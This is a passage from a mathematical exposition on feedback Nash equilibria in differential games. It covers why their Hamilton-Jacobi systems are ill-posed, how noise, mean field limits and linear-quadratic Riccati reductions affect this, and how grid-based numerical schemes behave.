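If each player cares at all about the other's position, p12 and p21 are both nonzero. We can then choose the signs of ξ1 and ξ2 to make the square root imaginary.

This happens even if the players have the same terminal reward. Suppose both receive x1(T) + x2(T). Each then pushes their own coordinate up with effort 1. A ripple that depends only on x1 + x2 splits into waves that travel at speeds 3 and 1 without growing. For a ripple that depends on r = x1 − x2, the equations become

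∂Z1/∂s = −∂Z2/∂r, ∂Z2/∂s = ∂Z1/∂r.

These are the Cauchy-Riemann equations from the tug-of-war game, up to a sign, and they have the solution

Z1 = ε e^(ks) cos(kr), Z2 = −ε e^(ks) sin(kr).

The players share a goal, but a small bonus for a larger x1 − x2 encourages player 1 and discourages player 2. They react to each other as opponents do along the x1 − x2 direction.

The steering game has the same weakness if we split its state into the parts x1 and x2 that the two players have moved, each starting at 1/2. As long as the rewards depend only on x1 + x2, nothing changes, and the equations are well-posed for a positive state. But if the rewards may also depend very slightly on x1 − x2, and so on which player has moved the state further, a ripple in that dependence grows over the whole game by a factor of roughly e^(0.3k), where 0.3 is the distance that each player moves the state. With k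 = 46, a ripple of one millionth would reach size 1. Whether the game is well-posed therefore depends on which rewards we allow when we vary the data.

Adding players does not remove the ill-posedness. If N players each steer one coordinate, a ripple that involves only x1 and x2 has the eigenvalues above (plus terms for the motion of the state), so any two players who affect each other are enough to cause it. If each player is affected only by the average of the others, p12 and p21 are of order 1/N, and a ripple of fixed wavelength grows at a rate of order 1/N. This is consistent with the weak reactions in large games that Cirant and colleagues describe. For any fixed N, however, sufficiently short ripples still grow arbitrarily fast.

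Cirant and colleagues also write open-loop equilibria as the solution of a system of partial differential equations. The unknowns are the players' adjoint variables as functions of time and the current state. In the two-player game above, the system is

∂q_i/∂t + q1 ∂q_i/∂x1 + q2 ∂q_i/∂x2 = 0, q_i(T, x) = ∂ψ_i/∂x_i.

For open-loop strategies, the matrix is q1ξ1 + q2ξ2 times the identity, which has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors in every direction, so disturbances only travel with the state. The terms that produce complex eigenvalues come from the players' reactions, which are absent when each player follows a fixed plan. Different paths may still meet before the end of the game, as they do in the steering game when both players want the state far from zero.

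### Controls that interact

If the dynamics or costs do not separate, a player's control can depend on both gradients, and the two diagonal entries of A(ξ) can differ. We write their difference as z·ξ. The eigenvalues are then real in every direction if and only if

(z·ξ)² + 4(v·ξ)(w·ξ) ≥ 0 for every ξ.

The new term is never negative, so interaction can make a game better behaved. For example, if player 2's running cost in the game with one state variable is u2²/2 + u1u2/2, the condition for real eigenvalues becomes 5p1²/4 + 2p1p2 ≥ 0. With p1 = 1, the eigenvalues are real when p2 ≥ −5/8, whereas without the interaction they are complex for every negative p2.

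With three or more state variables, the expression is generically negative for some direction ξ. If v, w and z are linearly independent, we can choose ξ perpendicular to z and v + w but not to v. The first term is then zero and w·ξ = −v·ξ, so the expression equals −4(v·ξ)², which is negative.

In the plane, generally no direction is perpendicular to both vectors, and exceptions exist. Bressan gives the example v = (1, 0), w = (1, 1) and z = (0, 2), for which the expression is

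4ξ1² + 4ξ1ξ2 + 4ξ2² = 2ξ1² + 2ξ2² + 2(ξ1 + ξ2)².

This is positive for every ξ, although v and w point in different directions.

A game with this property is easy to construct. Let each player steer their own coordinate, as before, but at the running cost u_i²/2 + 2u1u2. Let m1 be what a small increase in u2 is worth to player 1, and m2 what a small increase in u1 is worth to player 2. With a = m1ξ1 and b = m2ξ2, the expression is

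(4/9)(a² − ab + b²),

which is positive in every direction if m1 and m2 are not zero. If we replace the coefficient 2 by a number c, the game passes only if |c| is greater than 1. When one player changes their control by 1, the other's best reply then changes by more than 1, so players who took turns replying to each other at a given instant would move further and further from the equilibrium. Where the interaction is milder, the game fails the test, as it does without interaction.

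### Why zero-sum games pass

Players in a zero-sum game react to each other, but at equilibrium a small change in player 2's control has no first-order effect on the expression that player 2 maximises, and so none on player 1's, which is its negative. Hence v, w and z are zero, and A(ξ) is f·ξ times the identity. Bressan derives this by setting L2 = −L1 and p2 = −p1 in the general matrices.

The tug-of-war game shows how much depends on this cancellation. In its zero-sum version, where each player also receives what the other spends on effort, L1 = u1²/2 − u2²/2 and L2 = −L1. The equilibrium controls are still u_i = p_i, but both Hamiltonians become

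H1 = H2 = (p1 + p2)²/2.

All four entries of the matrix equal p1 + p2, so its eigenvalues are 0 and 2(p1 + p2), which are always real. In the original game, one more unit of player 2's downward pull reduces player 1's reward by one unit. Here player 1 still loses that unit, but player 2's extra effort also gives player 1 an equal amount of reward.

This version remains well-behaved even if the terminal rewards do not quite cancel. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives, for W = V1 + V2 and D = V1 − V2,

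∂W/∂t + (∂W/∂x)² = 0, ∂D/∂t = 0.

W satisfies a single Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which has a unique and stable viscosity solution, and D does not change with time. If each reward changes by at most ε, then W and D each change by at most 2ε, so each value function also changes by at most 2ε.

In general, though, the protection covers only games that are exactly zero-sum. Use the same effort costs, but let each player steer their own coordinate. Then

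v = (0, ∂W/∂x2), w = (∂W/∂x1, 0).

The vectors v and w are both zero if the payoffs cancel, because W is then zero everywhere. If the payoffs cancel only approximately, W generally has small but nonzero derivatives, v and w are perpendicular, and some direction fails the test. Long ripples then grow slowly, but the growth rate again has no upper limit as the ripples get shorter.

### From the frozen equations to the full ones

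The test applies to linear equations with frozen coefficients, but the Hamilton-Jacobi equations are nonlinear. Mathematicians have closed this gap in stages, and *On hyperbolicity and Gevrey well-posedness. Part one* (2016) recounts the history. After Hadamard's work on equations such as Laplace's, Peter Lax proved that linear systems with variable coefficients are well-posed only if their eigenvalues are real, assuming that the eigenvalues are distinct. Sigeru Mizohata removed that assumption in 1961.

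Métivier's *Remarks on the Well-Posedness of the Nonlinear Cauchy Problem* extends the result to nonlinear systems. He proves that, for systems with analytic coefficients, a single nonreal eigenvalue rules out even a weak form of stability. This form requires only that the error in the solution be at most a constant times some power of the error in the data, where the data error may include errors in as many derivatives as we like.

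The reason is that exponential growth eventually exceeds any power of k. A ripple with wavenumber k and size k^(−M) has small derivatives of every order below M. If it grows like e^(kbs), where s is the time to go, it reaches size 1 at s = M ln(k)/(kb), which shrinks to zero as k increases. For M = 5, b = 1 and k = 1000, this takes about 0.035 units of time.

Solutions may also fail to exist. Métivier shows that for most data with a given finite degree of smoothness, the problem has no solution above a certain lower degree of smoothness. Ndoumajoud and Texier (2020), in *On Métivier's Lax-Mizohata theorem and extensions to weak defects of hyperbolicity*, give a detailed new proof for fully nonlinear systems, which include the Hamilton-Jacobi equations of a game. They find data for which no such solution exists, however short the time interval or small the neighbourhood of the point where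 the eigenvalue is complex.

Real eigenvalues at the final time don't guarantee well-posedness either. In *The onset of instability in first-order systems*, Lerner, Nguyen and Texier (2015) prove that systems whose eigenvalues are real at the initial time but become complex immediately afterwards can be just as unstable. Ndoumajoud and Texier show that solutions of such systems can also fail to exist.

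A particular game may still have a feedback equilibrium when its equations are ill-posed. If the data are analytic, the Cauchy-Kovalevskaya theorem gives a solution near the final time, with any number of state variables. Quadratic rewards are a special case, and they lead to a solution near the final time whether or not the equations are well-posed, which Bressan and Shen attribute to the very special form of the data. Since these solutions are smooth, the resulting rules are a Nash equilibrium of the game with exactly those rewards. But almost all small changes to the rewards lead to a game whose solution is very different or does not exist.

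A game can also have Nash equilibria whose payoffs do not solve the Hamilton-Jacobi system. *Universal Nash Equilibrium Strategies for Differential Games* (2013) gives conditions under which two functions are the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium. Every smooth solution of the system satisfies these conditions, but so do some smooth functions that do not solve it. The negative result therefore concerns only equilibria that come from the system, and does not settle what players can achieve with other kinds of strategy.

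### Two verdicts on feedback equilibria

Bressan and Shen conclude that, apart from a few special cases, the Nash equilibrium "is not appropriate for the study of feedback strategies" in continuous time. More than twenty years later, Lam and Mészáros still call it "a challenging open question" whether the closed-loop systems of games without noise are well-posed, beyond linear-quadratic or highly symmetric cases. They are referring to games in which each player steers their own state, including those where the players' costs do not depend on each other's controls, such as the two-coordinate game above.

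The two statements are compatible because they concern different questions. Bressan and Shen ask whether the equations are reliable for general smooth rewards. Their test needs only the gradients at one point and shows that a disturbance there can grow without limit. Together with the theorems on nonlinear systems, this largely settles the question in the negative for smooth solutions and general data of finite smoothness.

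Monotonicity makes the open-loop problem well-posed, but the feedback equations can still be ill-posed. Strict monotonicity conditions constrain the second derivatives of the costs, and a ripple of frequency k and size k^(−M), with M greater than 2, changes those derivatives by an arbitrarily small amount when k is large. A strictly monotone game therefore remains monotone after we add the ripple, but its feedback equations can still amplify the ripple.

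The test does not determine whether the feedback equations have a solution for particular costs that are neither quadratic nor symmetric, or how long such a solution lasts. It also does not rule out a weaker notion of solution, with kinks or jumps, that would restore existence and stability, as viscosity solutions do for a single equation. No such theory exists for general systems with several state variables. *Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games with Non-Smooth Costs* names zero-sum and linear-quadratic games as the two cases in which more than a few results are known.

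## Adding noise to the dynamics

The equations for feedback Nash equilibria are ill-posed because arbitrarily short ripples in the rewards can grow arbitrarily fast. Random disturbances in the dynamics blur short ripples, because players who cannot steer the state precisely are little affected by patterns in the rewards that are much finer than the disturbances. Bressan and Shen therefore suggest adding noise as one way to repair the model. Noise makes the equations well-posed, but if it is weak, the solution can still be far too sensitive to small changes in the rewards to be useful.

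### The second-derivative term

Suppose that the state in the two small games follows

dx = (u1 + u2) dt + √(2ε) dB.

Here B is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement, and ε is now the strength of the noise. Over a short time h, the noise moves the state by a random amount z with mean zero and variance 2εh. The players maximise their expected payoffs.

In Bellman's principle, a player must now average the value function at time t + h over z. To second order,

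V(x + z) ≈ V(x) + z ∂V/∂x + (z²/2) ∂²V/∂x².

The middle term averages to zero and the last one to εh ∂²V/∂x². Dividing by h as before gives

∂V1/∂t + p1²/2 + p1 p2 + ε ∂²V1/∂x² = 0,

∂V2/∂t + p2²/2 + p1 p2 + ε ∂²V2/∂x² = 0.

Bressan and Shen write the noise as ε dω, where ω is a Brownian motion, which would give the coefficient ε²/2. But the equations they analyse have the coefficient ε, which corresponds to noise of size √(2ε). Lam and Mészáros also use this form.

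On its own, the new term replaces the terminal reward with its average over a normal distribution with variance 2εs, where s is the time remaining. The average of cos(kx) is e^(−εk²s) cos(kx), so doubling the wavenumber k quadruples the rate at which a ripple fades. The players' reactions make a ripple grow at a rate proportional to k, so the damping always exceeds this growth when k is large. Mathematicians call a system with such a damping term parabolic.

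Adding noise does not change the equilibrium rules of the two small games, because ∂²V_i/∂x² does not depend on x in either game, so the noise only adds a function of time to V_i. In the steering game, each player's expected cost rises from 0.125 to about 0.125 + 0.46ε. The noise changes the rules only when we perturb the rewards.

### When an equilibrium exists

Avner Friedman studied nonzero-sum games with noise in 1972, and Bensoussan, Frehse and Mannucci later proved existence theorems for games that end when the state leaves a bounded region. Hamadene and Mannucci (2017), in *Regularity of Nash payoffs of Markovian nonzero-sum stochastic differential games*, remove this restriction. Their state is a list of numbers that follows

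dx = f(t, x, u1, u2) dt + σ(t, x) dB,

where σ is a matrix that determines how strongly the noise acts in each direction. Their first theorem makes these assumptions:

- The noise acts in every direction. The matrix σ is smooth, bounded and invertible, its inverse is bounded too, and the players' controls do not affect it.
- Each player chooses from a compact set of controls.
- The static game at each time, state and pair of slopes has a Nash equilibrium, and the resulting Hamiltonians are continuous in the slopes.
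- The function f, the running costs and the terminal rewards are continuous and bounded, and the slopes of the rewards do not vary too abruptly.

The Hamilton-Jacobi system then has a solution for a game of any length and any number of state variables, and the resulting feedback rules form a Nash equilibrium. The value functions have continuous slopes. The theorem holds whether or not the players agree. The tug-of-war game satisfies its conditions for every ε > 0 if we limit the controls and flatten the rewards far from the starting state.

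For the proof, Hamadene and Mannucci first stop the game when the state leaves a large ball. They guess the slopes, compute the controls from them, and solve each player's equation with these controls fixed. Each equation is then linear and contains only one unknown function. The slopes of the solutions give new controls, and the procedure repeats. Because of the noise, the same bounds on the slopes, and on how quickly they change with the state, hold at every step. They use these bounds to pass to a limit, and then enlarge the ball. The argument proves existence but not uniqueness.

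Uniqueness and continuous dependence follow from a separate calculation if the slopes stay bounded. With one state variable, let δ(s) be the largest difference between the slopes of two solutions with time s to go, and suppose that a difference of δ in the slopes changes each Hamiltonian by at most Cδ. Noise acting for a time r turns a function of size at most M into one whose slope is at most M/√(πεr). Adding up the effects of the differences at all later times in the game gives

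δ(s) ≤ 2 δ(0) e^(C²s/ε).

If the rewards are the same, δ(0) = 0 and the solutions coincide. If they differ slightly, the error grows by at most a finite factor, no matter how short the ripples are. The problem is therefore well-posed for every positive ε, but the bound on that factor increases without limit as ε approaches zero.

The requirement that noise act in every direction cannot be dropped. In the game where each player steers their own coordinate and both receive x1(T) + x2(T), a ripple cos(k(x1 − x2)) in the rewards grows like e^(ks). Independent noise in the two coordinates damps this ripple at the rate 2εk². But if the same random shocks hit both coordinates, they leave x1 − x2 unchanged, so the ripple grows as before and the problem stays ill-posed however strong the shocks are. The advertising game also fails the requirement because, to keep the market share between 0 and 1,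 its noise must vanish when one firm has the whole market.

Hamadene and Mannucci also treat controls that jump when a slope changes sign. Their results cover a noisy version of the game that Cardaliaguet and Plaskacz studied, in which controls lie between −1 and 1 and effort carries no penalty, if the rewards are bounded and smooth enough. In the original game, a player's equilibrium payoff can jump as the starting state changes. Noise makes the payoff's slope continuous, so the payoff changes steeply instead of jumping.

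*Existence of Nash Equilibrium Points for Markovian Nonzero-sum Stochastic Differential Games* (2013) extends the existence result to dynamics where f is unbounded but grows at most linearly with the state. The players still cannot influence the size of the noise. In 2017, Hamadene and Mannucci wrote that the case where the dynamics depend on the whole past path was still open.

### How much sensitivity remains

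In the tug-of-war game with noise, a small ripple of wavenumber k grows at the rate

k − εk².

Ripples with k above 1/ε now shrink. Longer ones still grow, and the fastest has k = 1/(2ε) and grows at the rate 1/(4ε).

| ε | Typical random movement in one unit of time | Distance between peaks of the fastest-growing ripple | Its growth factor in one unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 12.6 | 1.3 |
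| 0.1 | 0.45 | 1.26 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |

With ε = 0.01, the growth rate is 25 per unit of time, so over the course of the game a ripple of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ in the slopes of the rewards grows as large as the players' original efforts. Nobody knows real payoffs that precisely, so the solution is useless for forecasting even though the problem is well-posed.

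To keep the growth factor below 10, ε must be at least about 0.11. The noise then typically moves the state by 0.47 during the game, almost half as far as one player's pull would move it if the other did nothing. So in this game, noise makes the equilibrium reliable only if its effect is comparable to the players' influence.

Bressan and Shen point out that measuring both time and the state in units of ε turns the equations for the slopes into the same equations with ε = 1. Making ε a hundred times smaller therefore has the same effect as making the game a hundred times longer, with rewards stretched to match, so the ripples have a hundred times as long to grow.

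Weak noise limits the growth of ripples much better when the conflict is mild. If the complex eigenvalues of the noiseless system make ripples grow at the rate γk, the fastest growth rate with noise is γ²/(4ε). In the boat example, where the players' gradients differ by 10°, γ is about 0.087. With ε = 0.01, ripples grow by a factor of at most about 1.2 in one unit of time.

Weak noise also helps where the noiseless system is only weakly hyperbolic, as when one player is indifferent. A ripple in the indifferent player's slope then disturbs the other player's slope by ks e^(−εk²s) times the ripple's size. This factor is at most about 0.43 √(s/ε), which is 4.3 for ε = 0.01 and s = 1.

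### As the noise vanishes

For a single Hamilton-Jacobi equation, the solutions with noise converge to the viscosity solution as ε goes to zero. The name comes from this limit, since ε plays the role of viscosity in the equations for fluids. One could try to define feedback equilibria for several players the same way, by solving the game with noise and letting the noise vanish.

Bressan and Shen tried this for the dynamics of the two small games, in the region where the players want to move the state in opposite directions. They looked for periodic travelling waves, which are solutions that repeat in space and keep their shape as they move. In the tug-of-war game, the simplest such waves stand still. For a small amplitude a they are approximately

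p1 = 1 + a cos(x/ε), p2 = −1 + a sin(x/ε).

The waves have wavenumber 1/ε, where growth and damping balance. If the average slopes do not add up to zero, the waves travel. Bressan and Shen prove that these waves exist by varying the wave speed until a periodic orbit appears around the constant solution.

As ε shrinks, the distance between the wave's peaks shrinks in proportion, but its amplitude does not change. The noise carries the state from one peak to the next in a time proportional to ε, so the players switch between stronger and weaker efforts ever faster, and their efforts do not converge to any ordinary feedback rule. The limit gives only how often each level of effort occurs near a given time and state. Bressan and Shen interpret this limit as a pair of "chattering" Nash strategies.

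Bressan and Shen prove that these waves, when small, are unstable to disturbances that repeat every two or more wave periods. A small wave barely changes the linearised equations, so ripples that grow around the constant solution also grow around the wave. In the tug-of-war game, the fastest-growing ripple has k = 1/(2ε) and is twice as long as the wave.

When disturbances have the same period as the wave and the opposed slopes differ in size, some solutions are arbitrarily close to a constant at the end of the game and settle into a wave as one works backward. Almost constant terminal slopes can therefore lead to rapidly oscillating efforts early in a long game, and disturbances with longer periods can then destroy the oscillation. Bressan and Shen call the behaviour of vanishing-noise solutions in this region "extremely irregular". Letting the noise vanish selects one equilibrium in Başar's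 games with memory, but it does not give a stable solution for opposed players with general rewards.

### Replacing opponents by a crowd

If each player is affected only by the average of the others, the reactions that amplify ripples become weaker as the number of players grows. Mean field games are the limit as that number goes to infinity. Lasry and Lions, and independently Huang, Malhamé and Caines, introduced them to approximate games with too many players to compute the Nash equilibrium directly. In a mean field game, each player responds to a distribution of states instead of to individual opponents, and no single player can change that distribution.

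For example, suppose each player moves their own state x at speed u, with independent noise, and the average starting state is 1. At time 1 a player pays (x + M)²/2, where M is the average final state of the crowd, in addition to the integral of u²/2. Each player therefore wants to offset the crowd's final position. If everyone expects a particular M, the best rule with time s to go is

u = −(x + M)/(1 + s),

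and the average final state is (1 − M)/2. The expectation is correct only if M = (1 − M)/2, so M = 1/3. A player who deviates does not change M, so the others have nothing to react to.

In general, a mean field equilibrium consists of a value function V(t, x) and a distribution m(t, x) of the players' states. With one state variable, they satisfy

∂V/∂t + H(x, ∂V/∂x, m) + ε ∂²V/∂x² = 0, V(T, x) = ψ(x, m(T)),

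∂m/∂t + ∂(m u*)/∂x − ε ∂²m/∂x² = 0, m(0, x) = m0(x),

where u* is the best control. One solves the first equation backward from the final time and the second forward from the start. There is only one value function, so the equations have no counterpart to the product p1 p2, which couples the slopes of two players' value functions. What remains is the difficulty of matching conditions at both ends, as in open-loop games, and the monotonicity condition from the section on open-loop equilibria helps here too.

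The limit of vanishing noise is also much better behaved. In the example, a player's expected cost from state x is

(x + M)²/(2(1 + s)) + ε ln(1 + s),

so it approaches the cost without noise in proportion to ε. Convergence can be slower in other games. For a general class of mean field games, including games where the effects of the crowd and of a player's own control do not simply add up, *Beyond separability* (2025) proves that the difference is at most of order √ε. This matches the classical rate for a single Hamilton-Jacobi equation. A mean field game without noise can also have several solutions. According to *On the rate of the vanishing viscosity approximation for Mean Field Games* (2026), small noise should then select one of them under suitable assumptions.

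### Bounds that hold for any number of players

Justifying the mean field approximation requires showing that the equilibria of N-player games approach the mean field equilibrium as N grows. For feedback equilibria, this means controlling N coupled equations, each in the states of all N players. Redaelli (2024), in *Short-time existence and uniqueness for some infinite-dimensional Nash systems*, calls these systems "notoriously hard to study" because of the strong coupling. For certain systems with infinitely many players, Redaelli proves that a unique solution exists if the game is short enough.

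The 2025 work of Cirant and colleagues allows longer games under either of two monotonicity conditions. One is the displacement monotonicity described earlier. The other, Lasry-Lions monotonicity, roughly requires a position's cost to rise as more players move there. Either condition may be violated slightly, but the allowed violation shrinks as the game gets longer. Each player must also have independent noise of some strength ε > 0. Shocks common to all players are allowed but cannot replace this individual noise. The estimates assume that the Hamilton-Jacobi system has a sufficiently smooth solution.

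In the displacement monotone case, Cirant and colleagues first write the open-loop controls as functions of everyone's current state and bound how fast these functions change with the state, independently of N and ε. They then treat the players' reactions in the feedback game as a small correction. If each player is affected only by the average of the others, this works once N exceeds a constant times 1/ε². The earlier bound of order 1/N on the squared distance between the open-loop and feedback paths then becomes a constant times 1/(εN).

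The strength of the noise matters far more in the Lasry-Lions case, where the constant in the bound is

e^(e^(C(1 + 1/ε))).

Even if C were only 1, this number would have about 26,000 digits for ε = 0.1. It is only an upper bound, so the true sensitivity may be much smaller, but the theorem gives little information about games with weak noise and a realistic number of players.

Suppose each of N players responds only to the average of K neighbours in a network. For a class of monotone games with pairwise interactions, Cirant and colleagues prove that the open-loop equilibria still approach the mean field equilibrium if K goes to infinity. For feedback equilibria, their proof also needs K to grow faster than √N, so with 10,000 players each should have far more than 100 neighbours. They do not know whether this second condition is necessary.

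Cirant and colleagues know of no proof that the N-player feedback system is well-posed without noise. But the equation expected to describe its limit as N goes to infinity is well-posed without individual noise, under suitable monotonicity conditions. They connect the two by letting the noise level ε shrink as N grows. In the displacement monotone case, the feedback equilibria converge to the mean field equilibrium without individual noise if ε shrinks more slowly than 1/√N.

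Lam and Mészáros prove that distributed equilibria, in which players respond only to time and their own state, converge to the mean field equilibrium with or without noise. If each player's state has fewer than four coordinates and the starting states are independent draws from one distribution without too many extreme values, the average squared distance between the players' paths in the two equilibria is at most of order 1/√N.

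## Linear-quadratic games and numerical methods

Engineers and economists routinely compute feedback Nash equilibria, although the underlying equations are ill-posed for general rewards. Many use linear-quadratic games, which have linear dynamics and quadratic payoffs, either as the model itself or as an approximation that a computer updates repeatedly. These games avoid this problem because they allow only quadratic value functions, but it returns as soon as the rewards can take other shapes.

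### Coupled Riccati equations

We keep the dynamics dx/dt = u1 + u2 and the effort costs u_i²/2, and let each terminal reward be a multiple of x²/2. With s as the time to go, the Hamilton-Jacobi equations are

∂V_i/∂s = p_i²/2 + p1 p2, for i = 1, 2.

Suppose that V_i = m_i(s) x²/2, so that p_i = m_i x. Every term is then a multiple of x², and comparing the coefficients gives

dm1/ds = m1² + 2m1m2, dm2/ds = m2² + 2m1m2.

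These are coupled Riccati equations for two unknown functions of time, which replace the two unknown functions of time and state. In the steering game both functions of time equal −1 at s = 0, and the equations give the feedback solution found earlier, m1 = m2 = −1/(1 + 3s).

The quadratic guess works because the slope of a quadratic function is linear, and products of linear functions are quadratic. A cubic term in V_i would put x² in the slope and x⁴ in its square. V_i would then need an x⁴ term, which would produce x⁶, and so on, so no finite list of coefficients would be enough.

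With n state variables, the guess is V_i = xᵀP_i x, where P_i is a symmetric matrix with n(n + 1)/2 different entries. If the game has no final time, the entries are constant and the equations become algebraic. Let the state follow dx/dt = Ax + B1u1 + B2u2, and let player i minimise the integral of xᵀQ_i x + u_iᵀR_i u_i. The equilibrium rules are

u_i = −K_i x, with K_i = R_i⁻¹B_iᵀP_i,

and the matrices P_i satisfy

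0 = Q_i + P_iF + FᵀP_i + K_iᵀR_iK_i, with F = A − B1K1 − B2K2.

The matrix F describes how the state moves when both players follow their rules, so each player's equation contains the other's unknown. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear–Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (Günther, Handwerker and colleagues, 2026) recalls that these equations are necessary and sufficient for a feedback equilibrium in linear rules, and proves the same for games in which the size of the noise depends on the state and the controls. The equations do not cover equilibria in nonlinear rules.

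### Two quadratic games

Suppose player 1 receives −x²/2 at the end and player 2 receives +x²/2, so m1 starts at −1 and m2 at 1. Player 1 wants the state near zero and player 2 wants it far from zero.

Neither m1 nor m2 can change sign, because the derivative of each is a multiple of itself. Their sum starts at zero, becomes negative at once and cannot return to zero. The difference m2 − m1 changes at the rate (m1 + m2)(m2 − m1), so it shrinks from its starting value of 2. Both m1 and m2 therefore stay between −2 and 2 however long the game lasts. With one unit of time to go, m1 is about −0.93 and m2 about 0.19. From x(0) = 1, player 1 pulls the state towards zero, player 2 pushes weakly away from it, and the state ends at about 0.56. The solution is smooth, so these rules are a feedback Nash equilibrium.

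But the slopes m1x and m2x have opposite signs at every state except zero, so the speeds of small ripples are complex and the equations are ill-posed. Near the final state of 0.56, a ripple of wavenumber k in the slopes of the rewards grows by a factor of roughly e^(0.4k) over one unit of time. A ripple of size one millionth with peaks 0.17 apart would become about as large as the players' efforts in that time.

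Now let both players receive +x²/2, so that both want the state far from zero. Then m1 and m2 are equal, dm/ds = 3m², and

m = 1/(1 − 3s),

which becomes infinite when the time to go is 1/3. In a longer game the quadratic solution does not exist. Each push makes further pushing more profitable, and under feedback rules it also makes the other player push harder. With open-loop plans the breakdown comes only at 1/2, and with a single player at 1. But the slopes have the same sign here, so at nonzero states the equations are hyperbolic until the solution blows up. Whether a quadratic solution exists therefore does not tell us whether the equations are well-posed.

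### Why the guess hides the instability

The Riccati equations are ordinary differential equations, so as long as their solution stays finite, a small error in the starting coefficients grows by a finite factor. For instance, if player 2 in the opposed game receives 1.01 times x²/2, the solution changes only slightly. But a quadratic function has no ripples, so the quadratic guess excludes the changes that make the equations ill-posed. Bressan and Priuli likewise object that the approach gives no insight into whether the solutions persist under small nonlinear changes.

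Real models depart from the linear-quadratic form. For example, prices and inventories cannot be negative, while a linear-quadratic game must allow every real number. Bressan and Nguyen therefore ask whether adding small nonlinear terms to a game's dynamics and costs leaves a feedback equilibrium close to the original one. For games with a final time, they call the answer "largely negative".

### Small changes in games without a final time

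For games that never end, Bressan and Nguyen obtained a positive answer with one state variable. Their state follows dx/dt = a0x + b1u1 + b2u2, and player i minimises

∫ e^(−γt) [R_i x + S_i x²/2 + u_i²/2] dt,

where γ is the discount rate and S1 and S2 are positive. They also assume that the state would return to zero without any control, or that it would move away faster than γ/2 and the players care enough about it to hold it back. For almost all values of the constants, each of the game's feedback equilibria, whether there is one or infinitely many, is stable, in the sense that after a small nonlinear change in the dynamics and costs there is an equilibrium close to it. On the whole line this also requires a limit on how fast the change grows with x.

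Two examples show what determines whether there is one solution or infinitely many. Let dx/dt = −x + u1 + u2 and γ = 1, and let (x − c_i)²/2 be player i's penalty for missing a target c_i.

- If both targets are 1, each player uses u_i = 0.358 − 0.264x, and the state settles at 0.47.
- If the targets are 1 and −1, the rules are 0.442 − 0.264x and −0.442 − 0.264x, and the state settles at 0.

To look for other equilibria, we differentiate the two Hamilton-Jacobi equations with respect to x. This gives two linear equations for the rates at which the slopes ξ1 and ξ2 of the players' costs change with x. Their determinant is

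D = (dx/dt)² − ξ1ξ2,

which is also the product of the two ripple speeds. Where D is not zero, we can solve for the rates, so we can start from slightly different slopes at x = 0 and continue in both directions. With opposite targets, D = 2.26x² + 0.195, which is never zero. The game therefore has infinitely many feedback equilibria, all but one of them with nonlinear rules. With the shared target, D vanishes at x = 0.28 and x = 0.60. A solution generally becomes singular at such a point, and near the linear rules no other solution passes smoothly through both.

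Ripples in the running costs do little harm here because they do not build up over time. They change the rates at which the slopes vary with x, and their peaks and troughs cancel along x. Shorter ripples cancel more completely.

Bressan and Priuli perturb the tug-of-war with running costs described earlier and show that the number of equilibria can change abruptly. If player 1 pays x and player 2 pays −x per unit of time, there are infinitely many equilibria around the one with constant efforts. If player 2 pays −1.01x instead, only the constant one remains. Other solutions still exist near any given state, but their oscillations now grow by a factor of about e for every hundred units of x in one direction, which violates the condition that costs grow at most linearly. Neither game meets Bressan and Nguyen's assumptions, which require S_i to be positive, so the two results do not conflict.

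*Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games with Non-Smooth Costs* studies games with continuous, piecewise linear running costs. If both players always want the state to move in the same direction, there is still exactly one acceptable solution. If they want it to move in opposite directions, there may be one, infinitely many or none, depending on the slopes of the costs.

Bressan and Wang (2012), in *On the Stability of the Best Reply Map for Noncooperative Differential Games*, leave the game unchanged and perturb the players' starting rules. Each player then repeatedly replaces their rule with the best reply to the other's previous rule. In the example, dx/dt = −x + u1 + u2, and players 1 and 2 receive ax − u1²/2 and bx − u2²/2 per unit of time, with discount rate 1 and 0 < a < b. The equilibrium efforts are u1 = a/2 and u2 = b/2 in every state.

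If both starting rules are linear functions of x with small slopes, the best replies to them are constant, and the replies to those constants are exactly a/2 and b/2, so the procedure reaches the equilibrium in two rounds. But if player 1's starting rule has a smooth bump slightly above the state where the game comes to rest, (a + b)/2, the replies never converge to the equilibrium, however small the bump and its derivatives are. At a distance d from the resting state, two rounds multiply the slope of the bump by about ab/(4d²). With a = 1, b = 2 and d = 0.1, the factor is 50.

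Both players in this example want the state to rise, and no other solution of the equations lies near the equilibrium. So a procedure can be unstable even when the equilibrium it is meant to find is stable. Bressan and Wang also give conditions under which the procedure converges for linear-quadratic games with any number of state variables, provided the rules stay linear in the state, apart from a constant.

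### What a computer finds on a grid

For general rewards, the direct numerical method is backward induction on a grid. The computer stores each player's value at states a distance h apart. Starting from the final time, it estimates the slopes at each grid point from the neighbouring values, solves the static game there, and updates the values for a slightly earlier time. As long as the static games have equilibria, it returns numbers.

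The reliability of the computed solution depends on how it behaves as the grid spacing h shrinks. A grid cannot represent ripples shorter than 2h, so a coarse grid suppresses the ripples that grow fastest. In the tug-of-war game, if the numerical scheme takes short time steps and estimates each slope from the two neighbouring points, a ripple of wavenumber k grows at the rate sin(kh)/h instead of k. The fastest-growing ripple has wavelength 4h and grows at the rate 1/h.

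| Grid spacing h | Growth factor in one unit of time | Rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ becomes | Data error of 10⁻⁶ becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.00015 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 490 |
| 0.025 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 24 | 2 × 10¹¹ |

Halving the spacing squares the growth factor. With exact rewards, the first three grids would all return efforts of 1 and −1 to seven digits, and a user would conclude that the calculation had converged. On the next grid, rounding errors would overwhelm the answer. With errors of one millionth in the rewards' slopes, the calculation would break down between the second and third grids. The growth law holds for small disturbances, so numbers above 1 in the table mean only that the solution is lost.

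Many numerical schemes add damping to keep calculations smooth. On a grid with spacing h, a standard choice has the same effect as noise of strength ε = h/2 in the dynamics, so refining the grid removes the noise. In the tug-of-war game, this damping lowers the fastest growth rate from 1/h to about 0.41/h, which still increases without limit as h shrinks. For a single Hamilton-Jacobi equation, by contrast, suitable schemes of this kind converge to the viscosity solution.

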